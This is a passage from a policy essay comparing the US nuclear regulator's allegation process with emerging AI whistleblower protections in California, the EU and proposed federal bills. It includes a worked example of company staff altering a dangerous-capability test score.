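This is much milder than the order the NRC gave Millstone's owner in 1996. The NRC also wrote that it remained confident the problem would not adversely affect the restart, citing safeguards such as independent verification of work and oversight by supervisors. That confidence is a little hard to reconcile with the finding, because quality assurance staff check other people's work and any reluctance among them to speak up is particularly worrying.

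Holtec was under pressure to finish. A Financial Times article by Jamie Smyth, reposted by nuclear-news as *Fall, fuel rod mishap and failed exams plague US nuclear revival effort* (2026), reports that the project had about $2.2 billion in government support and a contractual deadline of March 2027 to start supplying power. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC from 2012 to 2014, told the newspaper that the warning raised concerns that staff did not feel able to speak up and prevent accidents. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an energy think tank, thought oversight seemed to be working. Holtec denied that it had rushed and said it took the findings seriously and was addressing them.

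Both outside views have some support. The NRC found the problem before the reactor restarted and made it public, even though the office that signed the letter also oversees reactor inspections. But Holtec does not appear to have published its plan, and by November 30 the company had finished loading fuel and put the reactor's head back on, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

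## What a similar channel for AI developers would need

### What AI workers have in December 2026

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some AI workers who report safety concerns. Under its whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of the state's frontier AI rules or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee can tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to act. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

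SB 53 protects all employees who report a breach of SB 53, but only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The paper also describes this definition as ambiguous, so an engineer who builds data pipelines and discovers a danger could not be sure of protection. SB 53 does not protect contractors because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

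SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal process for anonymous reports and to update the reporter every month on the investigation. Each quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Employees may also use a state whistleblower hotline, but the law does not require any agency to reach a conclusion or reply.

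The EU comes closer to the NRC's model. In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a reporting tool for people who work with the companies that provide them. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which staff can ask follow-up questions while the person reporting remains anonymous, which the NRC usually cannot do with an anonymous alleger. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. It should report on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

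Protection against retaliation came later, because the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which works through each member state's law, was not due to cover reports about the AI Act until August 2, 2026. Before then, the main safeguard was confidentiality. The tool is only for suspected breaches of the AI Act. Members of the public have to use a separate complaints route and give their names, as the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* explains.

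At the federal level, the United States has only proposals. The leading one, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House. It would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security;
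- a security lapse that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology.

Under the bill, a worker would complain of retaliation to the Department of Labor, much as a nuclear worker does under Section 211, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill does not require any authority to evaluate the reported danger or reply to the worker. It protects reports to "the appropriate regulatory official", but the United States has no such official for many frontier AI risks.

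The Senate bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, and it does not appear to have become law since. In June, its sponsors also offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the best chance of a vote. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, has narrower protection, covering reports that a company broke federal AI law. The two members who wrote the draft introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending in committee.

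### Which of the NRC's tools exist for AI

A channel like the NRC's needs a defined activity to cover, and California and the EU have defined one for AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the state laws and the House draft all cover models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Federal law has no equivalent. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that a licensing system has emerged in practice. On June 12, for instance, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. A worker's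 warning could conceivably prompt a similar step, but workers cannot tell from an improvised power what they can report or to whom.

An evaluator also needs a standard to judge the concern against. NRC staff can compare a plant's conduct with its license and with detailed technical rules. The closest equivalent in AI is the safety framework that large developers must publish under the state laws, in which they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and describe how they will stay below them. Staff can check a company's conduct against its framework, but violations are hard to establish if the framework is vague. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This may be the more useful rule for many reports, since staff would have to judge whether the company told the truth rather than whether the model is safe.

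The power to inspect is strongest in the EU. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can demand information from a provider and fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. The Office can also evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough or if its scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* confirms that the evaluation can include access to source code. In the United States, the House draft would instead make large developers hire licensed private auditors every six months and show them unredacted material.

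Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which proposes legislation that would place evaluators inside the labs, much like the NRC's resident inspectors. An employee could raise a concern with one in the corridor, and the evaluator could look into it without the company knowing that anyone had complained. The legislation would also give the government power to block risky training. It is still only a proposal, and it comes from the head of a company it would regulate.

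Staffing may be harder than in the nuclear industry. A regulator would need people who can tell a badly run test from a falsified one, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them. Beri and Baker cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The EU can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, which helps if they have no ties to its developer. The caseload looks manageable, since the NRC handles fewer than 300 allegations a year and a channel restricted to a handful of frontier developers would probably get fewer.

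The power to penalize AI developers for retaliation is mostly missing. The NRC's rules allow penalties, but the federal AI bill provides only for compensating the worker. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, propose adding fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. They also want the bill to stop employers from threatening a worker's visa and to mention equity explicitly, since courts have not settled whether a fired employee can recover unvested shares. Both additions seem important in AI, where many researchers come from abroad and shares can be worth far more than back pay.

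California's law is stronger than the NRC's own process in that it lets a court grant temporary relief while the case continues. In deciding whether to grant it, the court must consider the chilling effect on other employees. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the law also requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

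### A worked example: an altered test result

Suppose an employee at an AI developer in California is on a team of six that tests whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. The latest model scores above the danger threshold in the company's published framework. A week later, the employee sees a lower score, just under the threshold, in a draft of the public safety report. The company plans to release the model in three weeks.

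SB 53 probably covers the employee, whose job is to test for catastrophic risk, but it is less clear what the employee can report. The statute protects a report that the company "has violated" the state's rules, and the company may not have done so until it publishes the false score. Before then, the employee might have to argue that the model poses a catastrophic danger, which is hard to show from one test. The federal bill would fit this case better, because hiding a dangerous result looks like a failure to respond appropriately to the danger.

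Suppose a regulator received the report under rules like the NRC's. Staff would ask for details that could confirm it, such as the original score, where the company keeps the logs, and who else saw them. The same details could expose the employee. If only two of the six people saw both scores, any question about the discrepancy would let the company narrow its search to those two, and its systems may record who opened the draft. An alleger at a large nuclear plant is harder to identify among hundreds of workers, although one on a small crew there has the same problem.

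The regulator could hide its interest by asking for the raw results of every dangerous-capability test on the company's last three models. This works only if the regulator makes such requests routinely, because managers would guess the reason for a first request that came a few days after the employee read the draft.

Writing to the company for an explanation at this stage would be a mistake, because the people who answer might be the ones who changed the score. They could delete the logs or repeat the test with weaker prompts until they got the lower number. The NRC's rules would normally rule out a request in these circumstances, though they did not prevent one at Peach Bottom. The regulator should first secure the logs and a copy of the exact model. It still has to ask the company afterwards, because there may be an innocent explanation. For instance, the team may have found that some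 test questions were in the model's training data and corrected the score.

This case is in one way easier to check than a report of sleeping guards, because an independent tester can repeat the test on the same model. The tester would need the version the team used, possibly without the safeguards added for public release, and enough skill to get the same performance from it. A lower score from a less skilled tester would be weak evidence against the team's result.

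Time is the larger problem. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Claude Fable 5.2 followed five months later, on November 9, according to the November 11 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. The table compares that gap with the intervals that the NRC, the AI Office and the US proposals use.

| Interval | Length |
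|---|---|
| Government access before release under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |
| First meeting of an NRC review board | Within 30 days |
| Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| AI Office feedback to a whistleblower | 3 months, exceptionally 6 |
| From Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 153 days |
| NRC status letters to an alleger | At least every 180 days |

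With release three weeks away, the company could release the model before an NRC-style board met. It might already have replaced the model by the time the first status letter was due. The regulator would therefore need something like the NRC's faster process for an overriding safety issue. But that process normally includes telling the company at once, which here would alert the people who altered the score.

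When a license is pending, the NRC can avoid this problem by delaying the license while it looks into the allegation. A regulator without authority over releases would have to choose between warning the company and letting the release go ahead. An inquiry after release would still be useful if the company runs the model on its own servers and can restrict it, but much less useful if the company has published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, because nobody can recall them.

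### Whether to pay for reports

The employee in this example might lose a great deal by speaking up. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases that ran from 1978 to 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of cases, a range that allows for missing information. Between 20 and 30 percent of the whistleblowers lost their jobs unjustly, and 43 to 57 percent suffered career damage.

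These percentages don't measure the risk an AI employee would face, because Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The sample therefore consists of well-known people whose reports succeeded, and retaliation may have made some of them well known. Only 13 percent sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to choosing famous cases. People using a channel that successfully kept their names secret would probably face less retaliation than the people in this sample did.

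Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting penalty, starting from the 10 to 30 percent that financial regulators pay. They suggest a higher share if the penalties are too small to make up for losing a lucrative career. Money was a motive in only 27 percent of their cases, but just four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal route that could have paid them. The better evidence comes from experiments, which show that rewards make people more likely to report, according to a review Beri and Baker cite. Experiments conflict on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

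The NRC does not appear to pay allegers. Its directive on allegations sets out no reward, and Section 211 compensates workers only for retaliation. Nuclear workers still use the program, so a safety channel can evidently attract reports without paying for them, at least from people who would not give up large sums of money by reporting.

Rewards would also do little under current US law. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000 per violation, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI. Reporting a danger that breaks no rule would earn nothing. Protecting equity would probably do more for AI employees than offering rewards, unless penalties became much larger.

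### Objections to an AI channel

Developers may worry about leaks. A report on a dangerous capability could contain trade secrets, or even the prompts that produce weapon instructions, and a regulator that collected such reports would be an attractive target for spies. To reduce this risk, the AI Office uses encryption and limits which staff can open a report. The House draft would let developers impose reasonable security rules on auditors, and evaluators working inside a lab could read sensitive files without removing them. The federal bill protects only "lawful" acts, so it would not excuse an employee who stole a model. Some risk of a leak would remain, but employees could also use the channel to report that their company was guarding its models badly, which could improve security.

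The channel could also fill up with weak or malicious reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and rewarded 47 people, and critics say that the 30 to 50 staff who sift the tips are far too few. Beri and Baker reply that false reports do little harm to compliance as long as they rarely lead to a penalty. That is fair about penalties, but an inquiry can also hurt a company by delaying a release. A regulator should therefore want some evidence before it delays one, but it should not dismiss a report because the person who made it has a grudge. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have had one, and all of their reports succeeded.

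Many serious risks involve no illegal conduct, as the 2024 open letter complained. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the federal bill's "substantial and specific danger" standard solves much of this problem, since federal employees have used it for decades and courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. But Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill adds a second condition, that the company failed to respond appropriately. An employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, to argue that the employee was not protected. They would delete the condition, which seems right. Even then, the bill would protect employees who speak up without ensuring that anyone could act on their concerns. If no rule covered a danger, an AI regulator could do what the NRC did at Palisades, which was to send a public letter and request a plan, although a company under commercial pressure might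 ignore it.

Finally, the regulator might have an interest in the industry's success. Congress created the NRC in the 1970s by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Under the House draft, AI companies would report safety incidents to a center in the Commerce Department, whose mission includes promoting American business. The European Commission advertises the AI Act as a way for Europe to lead in AI.

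A regulator that also promotes AI has a reason to find a warning unconvincing if it arrives just before an important release. Separating the two roles would help, but the NRC mishandled the Peach Bottom letter even though it had no duty to promote nuclear power. An AI channel would also need an outside check like the Inspector General's, and workers would need to be free to report elsewhere if the regulator did nothing. The federal bill would give them some of this freedom by protecting reports to any member of Congress. It does not protect employees who go to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues would protect going to the press as a last resort.
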